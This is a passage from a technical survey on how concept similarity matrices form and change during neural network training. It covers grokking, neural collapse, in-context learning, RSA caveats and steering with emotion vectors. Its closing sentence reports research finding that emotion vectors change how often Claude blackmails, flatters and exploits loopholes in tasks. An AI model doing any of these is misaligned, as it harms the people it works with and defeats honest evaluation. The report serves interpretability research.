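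a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting value and τ is a time scale that shrinks as the learning rate rises. This is an S-shaped curve. Its slope is 2a(s − a)/τ, so growth is slow while a is small, speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s.

If τ = 1, a₀ = 0.01, and the strength is 3 for the broad split and 1 for each finer split, the broad mode reaches half its final strength at time 0.95 and the finer modes at time 2.30.

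The formula also gives the similarity matrix. In the hidden layer, an item's coordinate along each mode is √a times its position in that mode, so the inner product of two items is the sum, over modes, of a times the product of their positions. The table gives the resulting cosines after centring.

| Time | Broad mode | Each finer mode | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
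| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.56 | −0.78 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.07 | 0.85 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 0.36 | 0.62 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

The matrix starts as a simplex pattern. Its blocks are clearest around time 1, when the network has learned to tell animals from plants but barely distinguishes the canary from the salmon. The blocks then weaken as the network learns the finer differences, so the contrast in the matrix can fall while the network is still learning.

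The middle stage also produces characteristic mistakes. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls, because the network learns what salmon and canaries have in common before it learns how they differ.

These stages depend on the network having two layers. With a single layer of weights, every mode approaches its final strength at the same relative pace, so both kinds of mode in the example would be about half learned at time 0.69.

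The starting weights determine how abrupt the change looks. For a mode of strength 1, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2 time units whatever the starting value. The halfway point comes at time 2.3 if a₀ is 0.01, but at 6.9 if a₀ is 0.000001. Smaller starting weights therefore delay the rise without slowing it, so it looks more sudden on a plot of the whole run.

Some categories are too weak to form at all. For a category of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features, in a dataset of Nₒ items and N_f features, Saxe and colleagues define the coherence

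C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

where SNR measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. The network learns nothing about the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, just enough to be learnable. One with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71 and would leave no block, however long the training.

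The exact solution assumes a linear network, slow learning, small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs. But Saxe and colleagues show that an earlier, nonlinear network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (Weinmann and Klopotek, 2026) reports a similar order in nonlinear networks that compress and rebuild grids of simulated magnetic spins. Those that learned successfully captured the overall magnetisation first and then the energy, which depends on how neighbouring spins align. Deep networks with moderate or high learning rates got stuck before learning either.

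### Class similarities in vision networks

Filus and Żarski (2026), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, tracked class similarity matrices over 400 epochs (passes through the training data). They trained six image classifiers on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They used the weights into each class's output neuron as its concept vector, so they needed no test images.

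After five epochs, the matrix of ResNet18, a convolutional network, already had large blocks for animals and artefacts. The blocks were much weaker in SwinV2, a transformer, but by epoch 200 the two matrices looked almost the same. The broad arrangement formed well before the networks finished learning to classify. Agreement with the WordNet hierarchy rose mainly in the first 25 epochs, while most of the gains in accuracy came over the first 50 to 100.

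Filus and Żarski describe three phases: a surge, a refinement and a stable period. In the surge, each class and the classes most similar to it move closer together, with a peak around epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in transformers. In the refinement, similar classes move apart again and agreement with WordNet falls slightly. This resembles the rise and partial fall of the canary–salmon cosine, although these networks are far from linear.

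One unusually dissimilar pair of classes can shift their agreement score for the whole matrix, because the score subtracts each matrix's lowest entry before taking a cosine between the matrices. However, they found similar trends with ordinary distance measures.

In some networks, the arrangement hardly changes once it has formed. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park (2026) trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the angle between three of them, without providing the cities' coordinates. A map of the cities formed in roughly the first 15% of training, then stayed essentially fixed while errors continued to fall.

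### When further training erases the blocks

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied cases where the blocks fade much further. They started from the observation that language models learn which passages have related meanings, although the theory of neural collapse predicts otherwise. Most long passages in the training data occur only once, so each has a single correct next word. Under those conditions, the theory predicts a simplex pattern, which does not reflect which passages have related meanings.

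To study this, they trained small transformers on an artificial language with two colours and four shapes, each of which has three variants. Each of the 800 inputs contains a unique ID number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768 dark_red small_circle". The correct output is one of eight labels, here "red_circle". The training objective treats "red_circle" and "red_square" only as different answers, so nothing in the labels indicates that they are related.

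Zhao and colleagues wrote down two hypothesis matrices in advance:

- In the semantic matrix, each entry is the number of attributes that two inputs share: 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue square.
- In the label-only matrix, each entry is 1 if the labels are the same and 0 otherwise.

They then correlated both with the Gram matrix of the network's last-layer activations throughout training. By epoch 30, the largest network's matrix had the graded blocks of the semantic hypothesis, and for some networks the correlation was close to 1. By epoch 10,000, the differences between labels had faded and the matrix had moved towards the label-only pattern.

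The semantic correlation alone is a poor measure of this fading because the two hypotheses overlap. Out of every eight inputs, one has the same label as a given input, four share only its colour or only its shape, and three share neither. The two hypothesis matrices therefore correlate at 0.71, so a fully collapsed network would still have a semantic correlation of 0.71. To address this, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis without the same-label pairs. The semantic correlation again rose early and weakened later, so the early blocks did reflect relations between different labels.

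The second language is closer to English. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and optional adjectives, and the network predicts the object. There are ten classes of subject and ten of verb, and each combination allows a different class of object. Some verb classes are much more common than others. The semantic blocks were again clear at epoch 30 and weaker at epoch 10,000, though some differences between labels remained.

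In the third language, brackets mark a sentence's tree structure, and the last word's category depends on an earlier word, which the network has to find using that word's position in the tree. The blocks were clear at epoch 200 and still faintly visible at epoch 10,000.

Width had more effect than depth in the second and third languages. In the first two languages, larger networks matched the semantic matrix better early on and also moved further towards collapse, so a lack of room for separate directions did not cause the early blocks. In the third language, networks with a width of 8 or 16 kept more of the semantic structure than wider ones. A simplex of 16 labels needs 15 dimensions, which fit in a width of 16 but not 8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree structure is harder to learn and may also favour the coarser arrangement.

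### How unrelated labels produce related vectors

To explain the early blocks, Zhao and colleagues used a model without attention or depth. It has a vector for every ID, colour and shape. For each input, it adds the relevant vectors, scales the sum to length 1 and predicts a label.

When this model learns from one red circle, it changes the vector for "red", which moves every other red input too. Suppose there are m inputs per label, and let B be a table that records which attributes each label has. After the first training step, the change in the inputs' vectors is approximately proportional to

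W(I + mBᵀB)

where the columns of W are target directions for the labels, arranged as a simplex. With m = 5, a red circle moves towards the "red circle" target with a weight of 11, towards each label that shares one attribute with a weight of 5, and towards the others with a weight of 0. The semantic relations enter through the inputs' shared parts, even though the labels carry no information about them.

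Zhao and colleagues also proved that the best solution in this model is a simplex. Because each input has a unique ID, the model can give it any vector, so it can eventually cancel the effect of the shared attributes. Both proofs hold the targets fixed. The first also assumes a nearly neutral starting point, and the second assumes that training reaches the best solution. Simulations that also trained the targets went through the same two stages.

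Without the scaling to length 1, the model keeps its semantic structure even at the end of training, so whether blocks eventually disappear can depend on a detail of the network's design.

The main caveat from Zhao and colleagues is that their networks saw the same data up to 10,000 times, while language models usually see most of their training text only once, so a real model may never reach the late stage. Short passages also recur with different next words, which gives the labels some semantic information after all. Still, the results rule out the common interpretation that blurrier blocks in a series of matrices always come from a less trained network.

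### Grokking and the timing of structure

In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers first reported it in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) proposed a theory that explains grokking by how networks learn representations. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) follows this line of work. It cites evidence that transformers arrange the numbers in circles, and tracks how such a loop forms during grokking.

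The row order can hide this circle. A network could place the numbers 0 to 11 in steps of 150 degrees instead of 30, and adding numbers would still correspond to adding angles. In that arrangement, 0 and 5 have a cosine of 0.87, while 0 and 1 have a cosine of −0.87. A matrix with its rows and columns in numerical order would show stripes rather than one band along the diagonal.

Whether structure seems to form before or after accuracy rises depends on what researchers measure. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), the effective number of dimensions in the hidden layers fell sharply before grokking in every run. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, studied the vectors for the numbers and found that their effective rank, another count of the directions in use, took at least 10,000 more steps after grokking to settle.

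| Measure | When it changes, relative to test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synchronisation of the circular patterns | About 1,700 steps before |
| Effective dimensions of the hidden layers | Before |
| Loop in the number vectors | About 1,000 steps after |
| Effective rank of the number vectors | At least 10,000 steps after |

The step counts are not directly comparable because the networks, tasks and definitions differ. But the table makes it hard to claim that the representation forms at a single moment.

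A matrix taken at the moment of grokking can also misrepresent the final arrangement. Truong compared two networks with slightly different limits on the overall size of their weights. At grokking, their effective ranks were about 46 and 48. After further training, one was still about 42, while the other had fallen to about 12. Truong recommends checking that a measure has levelled off before treating it as final, but in some runs the rank levelled off and later collapsed a second time.

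The delay depends partly on the network's design. A transformer without layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, had completed 87% of the fall in rank by the time of grokking. Adding only layer normalisation reduced this share to 25%.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) used transformers with two or three layers and about 290,000 parameters, and leaves open whether its findings extend to large models and real data. Grokking also depends on the set-up. A network may learn the general rule straight away if it has plenty of training examples, and may never learn it if it has too few.

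### Reorganisation within a prompt

A language model's concept vectors can also change while its weights stay the same. In *In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) placed familiar words such as "bird", "milk" and "opera" at random on a grid, so neighbouring words had no special connection in meaning. They then wrote a long prompt by moving from each word to a neighbouring one, and gave it to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

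They averaged each word's activations after layer 26 and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the prompt grew from 400 to 1,400 tokens, the plot came to resemble the grid. In a similarity matrix, the values for neighbouring words would rise.

To quantify the change, they used *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours on the grid:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = Σ (hᵢ·hᵢ + hⱼ·hⱼ − 2hᵢ·hⱼ)

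where hᵢ is the average vector for word i. The second form shows that the energy can be read directly from the Gram matrix. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy at choosing a valid next word began to rise rapidly, and the researchers concluded that the reorganisation helps the model to do the task. Low energy alone does not imply a grid, since it would be zero if all the words had the same vector. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) therefore also measures how well the distances between all the words match their distances on the grid. It confirms the main result, but in some combinations of model and layout the structure forms early and then degrades.

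*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that induction circuits, a simpler mechanism, are enough for the task, and proposes another origin for the geometry. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One head copies information about each word to the next position, and another uses that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Disabling these heads made the model much worse at the task.

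The copying step alone could produce such a pattern, without the model representing the ring as a whole. Suppose ten words form a ring, and their original vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. At each position, the model adds the previous word's vector to the current word's. Each word follows its two neighbours equally often, so its average vector becomes its original vector plus half of each neighbour's. The cosines between these averages are 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0 for the rest. These values form a ring pattern, and after centring, the first two principal components contain about 60% of the variance.

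Averaging could also make structure seem to emerge as the prompt gets longer. Early on, a word may have followed only one of its neighbours, so its average is skewed towards that neighbour. More text balances the average even if the model treats every word the same way. Ransome explains in a replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, that the averages in the original experiment come from a window of recent text. Researchers could separate averaging from a real change in the model by comparing early and late windows in which every word has followed each of its neighbours the same number of times.

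Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found evidence that local copying is not the whole explanation. They mixed walks on two graphs in one prompt and found both layouts in the activations at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. They conclude that the model both infers the overall structure and uses induction circuits. A similarity matrix would blend the two layouts, because inner products from perpendicular sets of directions add together.

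### How far the crystal analogy goes

The word "crystallisation" suggests more than a matrix gaining a pattern. In the fuller analogy, the first concepts to form act as seeds that shape what the network can learn next and reinforce themselves as they grow, so the final structure depends on the order of events. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, is then like reheating the surface of a solid crystal.

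The theory of Saxe and colleagues supports one part of this, that growth is self-reinforcing, because a mode grows faster once the network has learned some of it. But each mode in their solution grows independently of the others, so learning to separate animals from plants doesn't affect learning to separate birds from fish. The network learns the broad split first because it is stronger in the data. Stages in a fixed order are therefore not evidence of path dependence.

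Core Francisco Park's city experiments give better evidence, because networks trained on the same task from different random starts ended up with noticeably different arrangements. Training on several tasks reduced these differences. Park also added 100 invented cities to a network that had already learned all seven tasks. The network could use the new cities in other tasks when the new examples involved angles, but not when they involved distances. Whether the new cities fit into the earlier structure therefore depended heavily on the later training.

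A more direct test of seeding is to fix one concept's position and see where the others end up. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* did this with a small network that compresses colours. The researchers pulled red towards a chosen position, and the other hues formed a colour wheel around it. However, fixing red's position may only rotate the wheel, which would leave the similarity matrix unchanged. Training also pushed vivid colours towards a plane, vectors towards length 1 and different colours away from one another. Comparing the matrix with one from a network trained without the pull on red would show whether red had acted as a seed.

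Critics of the analogy point out that a crystal has *long-range order*, meaning that its pattern repeats, so the position of one atom helps predict the positions of atoms far away. Even a liquid has short-range order between neighbouring atoms. By this standard, a few blocks of related concepts are weak evidence of crystal-like structure. A circle of months comes closer to long-range order, because the similarity of any two months depends only on the time between them.

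Another objection to the comparison with crystals is that a crystal grows by taking material from its surroundings, while a fact can belong to several bodies of knowledge at once. When a researcher scales all the vectors to length 1, the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix add up to the number of concepts, so one can grow only if others shrink. But this constraint comes from the scaling and doesn't mean that the network has a limited supply of anything.

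The results from Zhao and colleagues also fit the analogy awkwardly, because their blocks dissolved under the same training that had produced them, without anything equivalent to reheating. Some substances do first form an unstable crystal and later change into a more stable one, so the analogy can fit both lasting and fading blocks, but it doesn't predict which will occur.

### Telling a sudden transition from a gradual change

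Physicists require more than a steep curve to call a change a phase transition. Weinmann and Klopotek explain that in magnets the change is truly sharp only in an infinitely large system and is spread over a range of temperatures in a finite one. A good sign of a transition is therefore that the change sharpens as the system grows.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) applies this kind of test to networks of eight sizes and concludes that grokking is a phase transition. Its evidence concerns weight updates, so it doesn't show that a concept matrix changes in the same way. One of its tasks has only four examples, used for both training and testing, so that task cannot involve delayed success on new examples.

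*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks the spectral entropy of the representations, which falls as their variation concentrates in fewer directions. It describes the drop as "phase-transition-like" and does not claim that every system that groks must show it. Some learning algorithms grok without having a comparable representation.

A gradual change can look sudden for several more ordinary reasons, the simplest being too few checkpoints. If a block takes 5,000 steps to form and the researcher saves the network every 10,000, the block may be absent from one matrix and complete in the next. *How to Tame Grokking* reports a few abrupt reorganisations in its unsmoothed curves. Closely spaced checkpoints around each reorganisation would show how long it takes.

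Thresholds can also make gradual change look sudden. Suppose the cosine between dog and cat rises steadily from 0.48 to 0.52 while the cosine between dog and truck stays at 0.50. Dog's nearest neighbour changes from truck to cat in a single step. Cluster labels and counts of correct answers can jump in the same way, so it is safer to plot the similarities as well.

A logarithmic time axis can also make a gradual change late in training look abrupt. A change between steps 50,000 and 60,000 takes up less than a tenth of the space of one between steps 100 and 1,000, even though it lasts eleven times as long. Averaging over runs has the opposite effect. If each run changes abruptly at a different time, the average curve rises smoothly, so each run needs its own curve.

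Changes in the training schedule are another possible cause. In the colour experiment, the arrangement became more spherical around step 5,000, just as the researchers strengthened the pressure towards vectors of length 1. A researcher can test this by holding the settings constant, or by moving the schedule change to a different step and checking whether the structure appears earlier or later to match.

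Even a sharp change with none of these problems would not show that concepts form like crystals. A crystal usually has to wait for a chance fluctuation large enough to start its growth, so identical samples can begin to crystallise at very different times. The equations of Saxe and colleagues require no such fluctuation, and the data and starting weights fix the timing. Researchers could test which account fits by training many copies from the same starting weights, changing only the order of the examples. Widely scattered transition times would favour the crystal account, while nearly identical times would favour steady growth that only looks sudden.

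## Whether the network uses the structure the matrix shows

A block that passes the tests against chance is present in the activations. Researchers often want to claim more, such as that the network's layers built the grouping instead of inheriting it from the words in the texts, or that the grouping affects the network's behaviour. These claims need separate evidence, because a network can contain a grouping that its later layers don't use, and it can also use relations that barely appear in the matrix.

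### The same outputs from different matrices

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different similarity matrices. The two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues studied shows why. Its first layer of weights, W₁, turns an input x into hidden activity, and its second layer, W₂, turns the hidden activity into an output. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

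Multiplying a layer's hidden activity by an invertible matrix Q doesn't change the network's output if the next layer applies Q⁻¹ first. The similarity matrix also stays the same if Q is a rotation, but it usually changes if Q stretches some directions more than others.

A stretch can even erase the blocks in matrix A, the four-concept example. These hidden vectors produce matrix A:

| | Shared | Animal or vehicle | Dog or cat | Car or truck |
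|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.74 | 0.59 | −0.32 | 0 |
| **car** | 0.74 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.32 |
| **truck** | 0.74 | −0.59 | 0 | −0.32 |

Suppose we divide the second column by √7, or about 2.65, so that its entries become 0.22 and −0.22. Every pair of concepts now has a cosine of 0.71, and the blocks are gone. If the next layer multiplies its weights for that coordinate by √7, the outputs stay the same, so the network still distinguishes animals from vehicles as well as before, even though the matrix no longer shows the distinction.

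How much this matters depends on training. Saxe and colleagues found that when a network starts from small random weights, Q is close to a rotation after training. Two such networks had different neurons but nearly identical similarity matrices. Two networks that started from large random weights learned the same outputs but had clearly different similarity matrices.

In networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights, the Gram matrix of the hidden activity, H, also predicts how similar the outputs are. The Gram matrix of the outputs is H², so each eigenvalue is squared. In matrix A, the eigenvalue for animals against vehicles is 1.4 and the one for dog against cat is 0.2, a ratio of 7. The ratio would be 49 in the outputs, so broad categories would be more prominent there than in the hidden activity. This relation did not hold in the networks that started from large weights.

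### When only one matrix is possible

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network and asked which of them share the same similarity matrix. In their example task, the network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy.

If a network only has to give the right outputs for its training data, its hidden vectors can be arranged in almost any way. In one demonstration, the weights were chosen so that the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant. The resulting similarity matrix was highly structured, but the structure was unrelated to the items' hierarchy. A matrix can therefore pass a test against chance and still reveal nothing about the task.

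Two additional requirements each leave only one possible matrix:

- If the hidden activities and the output weights have the smallest possible sum of squares, the matrix follows the hierarchy.
- If the weights of both layers have the smallest possible sum of squares, the matrix reflects both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

The example with matrix A shows why keeping the values small removes the freedom to stretch a coordinate. Suppose the hidden values for "animal or vehicle" and the output weights applied to them each contribute 1 to the sum of squares, for a total of 2. Dividing the hidden values by √7 and multiplying the weights by √7 raises the total to 1/7 + 7, or about 7.1. Any other stretch of that coordinate also gives a total above 2.

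Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random through the set of equally good solutions and correlated their matrices along the way. When each network met one of the two requirements, the correlation stayed constant, but it was imperfect if they met different ones, even when they computed the same function. When either network met neither requirement, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably. RSA is therefore a sound way to compare what two networks compute only if there is reason to think the same requirement constrains both.

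Networks that perform best on new data can still have nearly arbitrary similarity matrices, and so can networks that best tolerate noise in their inputs. Requiring the best tolerance to noise in the weights, however, leads to a unique matrix. An error in a first-layer weight passes through the output weights, and an error in an output weight is multiplied by the hidden activity, so keeping the output weights and hidden activity small limits how much these errors change the output.

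A nonlinear network's similarity matrix can also change without changing the network's predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. They could also change the matrix without affecting any output, for instance by adding neurons that respond to the input but have no outgoing weights.

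Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a matrix that looks like an elephant. The digit network was trained from small initial weights, and before the rearrangement its matrix followed the digit classes. But the proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, and it is unclear how close a large language model comes to either kind of minimum.

### When small weights do not settle the matrix

In the four-neuron model from Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, turning the neurons' preferred directions around the circle changes the Gram matrix even though the weights stay the same size. A neuron with preferred direction w responds to a direction x with

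max(0, w · x)

If all four preferred directions turn by an angle φ away from the test directions, the entry for neighbouring test directions becomes sin φ cos φ. The other entries stay the same.

| Turn φ | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for neighbours | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0 |

The neurons lose no information at any angle, because they form two opposite pairs. Within each pair, subtracting one neuron's activity from the other's gives w · x, including its sign. The two pairs give two coordinates at right angles, which are enough to recover x.

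The matrix changes because each neuron cuts off negative values separately. Turning the preferred directions rotates the neurons' weights in the input plane but does not rotate the activity vectors in their four-dimensional space, so the angles between the activity vectors can change.

With more neurons, the effect shrinks. If n is a multiple of 4 and each neuron still responds to half the circle, the entry varies over a range of

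(2/n) tan(π/n)

The range is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.025 for 16. It grows again if each neuron responds to a narrower part of the circle. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one network with 15 neurons, noisy training lined them all up along four directions, which kept drifting, and the matrix drifted with them. In other runs, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons without favouring any angle.

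Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect with images. They trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and rebuild them, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. For networks with 15 active neurons, they estimated the angle of each network's code and compared it with the cosine between the network's codes for two images rotated 25 degrees apart. The size of the angle correlated with the cosine (0.76) but not with the error in rebuilding the images (0.03). CKA between pairs of networks also fell sharply as their angles diverged. A researcher could easily have read these differences as evidence that the networks had solved the task in different ways.

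The equivalence holds only when the task treats all positions on the circle alike. If upright characters mattered more than tilted ones, the angle could affect performance. Most concept lists, such as lists of animals and vehicles, have no such symmetry, so this problem is more likely to affect cyclic concepts such as hours or compass directions.

### Why easy features dominate the matrix

Even when a network relies equally on two features, one can take up far more of its activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one position, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other positions was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including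 on new lists.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%.

To see what this does to a similarity matrix, suppose the shares are exactly 50% and 5%, and the remaining 45% is different for every input. After centring, the cosines are:

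| What two inputs have in common | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Both features | 0.55 |
| Only the easy feature | 0.45 |
| Only the hard feature | −0.45 |
| Neither feature | −0.55 |

The heatmap would show two large blocks for the easy feature. Within each block, the hard feature would make a difference of only 0.1, which a reader could easily overlook. The matrix would correctly show how the activity is arranged, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the network relies ten times as much on the easy feature as on the hard one.

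The bias also affects comparisons between networks. In the 2025 paper, networks that had learned both features looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features. In the 2024 study, cosine distance gave similar results to Euclidean distance.

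The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Hard features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their variance over more directions. The gap disappeared only when the researchers both taught the hard feature first and counted all the activity related to its inputs.

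Other properties of the data had similar effects. A feature present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than an equally easy one present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally took up more variance in the decoder, the part that produces the output.

The bias does not always favour the easiest feature. In one experiment with images, colour was the easiest feature for both ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets to learn. The ordinary networks represented colour most strongly, but the ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, favoured shape. A researcher therefore can't correct a matrix by assuming that every simple feature is exaggerated.

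Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the networks used the weak signal. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the network's average activity with the feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of this difference to the activity or subtracted them. This could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input without changing its answers about the other. Reversing answers about the hard feature took a smaller change, because the activity differed less between that feature's two values. So a direction with little variance can have a large effect on behaviour.

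Ignoring variance and treating every direction equally would exaggerate noise, because the last hidden layer in these experiments has many directions and the two outputs can depend on only two of them. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first working out what the network can do, then looking for the activity behind each ability. A researcher who knew that the network could report the hard feature would have reason to look beyond the two obvious blocks.

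The same 2025 paper gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the intermediate results can be thoroughly scrambled even though the calculation is systematic. Nothing suggests that neural networks learn this technique, but it shows that a system can use information without representing it in any form that a similarity matrix would reveal.

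### What the input embeddings already contain

Some of the structure in a layer's matrix may come from the words in the texts rather than from anything the layers compute. Hollowell tested this for the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B by repeating the method with input embeddings, which the model looks up before its first layer runs. For each of the 205,200 stories, Hollowell averaged the embeddings from the 50th token onward. The average does not depend on the order of those tokens, so this baseline reflects which words a story contains but not how they fit together.

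| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and rated valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and rated arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Same for valence, without the cleanup step | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Same for arousal, without the cleanup step | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

Much of the structure in the matrix can be found in the embeddings, before any processing by the layers. Clusters from the embeddings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.48 with those from layer 31, about the same as the lowest value between any two runs of k-means at layer 31.

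Even the embedding figures may depend little on what Gemma learned. If each token had a random vector instead of its real embedding, stories that share many words would still have similar averages. The matrix would then reflect the vocabulary Claude chose for each emotion. Repeating the baseline with the embeddings shuffled among the tokens would show how much of the 0.48 depends on Gemma's embeddings. Hollowell suggests a related check using a different model's embeddings.

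If the real embeddings did better than shuffled ones, Gemma would have learned the extra structure during training, possibly from which words occur together, but its layers would inherit that structure from the embeddings. A claim that "the network built this" should therefore specify whether "the network" means the layers alone or the whole model, including the embeddings.

Hollowell concludes from the rise in arousal that the network has to build this axis itself. The layers do contribute, since the correlation rises whether or not the cleanup step is included. But the baseline measures arousal only on the second principal component, and the signal could be in other components. At layer 26, the second component alone correlates with arousal at 0.41 in absolute value, while the best combination of the second and third reaches 0.71. A fairer test would fit a combination of several components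 to the human ratings at the embedding layer, as Hollowell did at layer 31, and check it on emotions left out of the fit. If arousal were already easy to recover from the embeddings, the layers would have made it more prominent rather than created it.

### How the vectors behave on natural text

On ordinary documents, Gemma's emotion vectors respond together in a pattern that correlates with their cosine matrix at r = 0.907. The two differed most for quiet, unpleasant emotions with similar meanings, whose vectors are close together but tended to respond one at a time.

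Hollowell searched 47,274 documents but kept the full readings only for the 723 where at least one emotion vector had its strongest responses. These documents contain about 3% of the tokens. The agreement could differ in text with little emotional content.

More importantly, the test does not show that Gemma uses the vectors. Hollowell calculated each response by taking the inner product of an activation and an emotion vector, but did not test whether Gemma's later layers make the same comparison. The neurons without outgoing weights in Braun and colleagues' experiment would pass this kind of test because they respond consistently to the input, even though removing them would have no effect.

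The strongest responses also show that a vector can identify emotional passages without marking which words express the emotion. For 90 of the 171 emotions, the strongest response was on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numbers were part of placeholders for people's names, such as "NAME_1". Across all the emotions' top 20 documents, 148 documents contained the emotion word, but the strongest response was on that word in only nine.

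Distinctions within a block can disappear in the strongest responses. Hollowell listed the 20 strongest passages for each of 16 words related to fear. The 320 entries contained only 72 different peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, even though the cosines distinguish these words slightly.

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used a method that comes closer to measuring what the network uses. They looked for "expert neurons", whose activity separates sentences about a concept from other sentences, and counted two concepts as similar if they shared many of these neurons. In the largest of three Pythia language models, this measure correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.79, close to the 0.84 agreement between people. Cosines between vectors for single words correlated with the ratings at 0.25 at most.

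The comparison favours expert neurons because that method uses hundreds of sentences about each concept, while the single-word vectors have no context. Cosines between vectors averaged over the same sentences would be fairer. The expert-neuron method comes from research that controlled a model's text by changing the activity of such neurons, but Fedzechkina and colleagues did not change any neurons in this study. Their result shows that the neurons carry information about the concepts, but not whether these models use it.

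### Steering with emotion vectors

Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activity along it and checking whether the output changes. *Steering* does this by adding a concept vector to the activations while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether emotion vectors affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences.

The researchers listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Claude chose between the two activities in every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. The researchers used these choices to calculate each activity's Elo score, a rating from chess that rises with each win, and rises more when the opponent is strong. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored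 583.

The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the activity's description activated the emotion vectors. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

For the steering test, they divided the activities in half. They added an emotion vector to the activations for one half, left the other half unchanged, and repeated the comparisons. The added vector was half as long as an average activation. They did this separately for 35 emotions.

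Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an opponent would win about 77% with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions, the change in Elo from each vector correlated at 0.85 with the earlier correlation between that vector's response and the preferences.

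This is much stronger evidence of use than co-activation, because the researchers changed the vectors' strength themselves and Claude's choices changed in the direction the earlier measurements predicted. The paper also reports that emotion vectors affect how often Claude blackmails, flatters and exploits loopholes in tasks.

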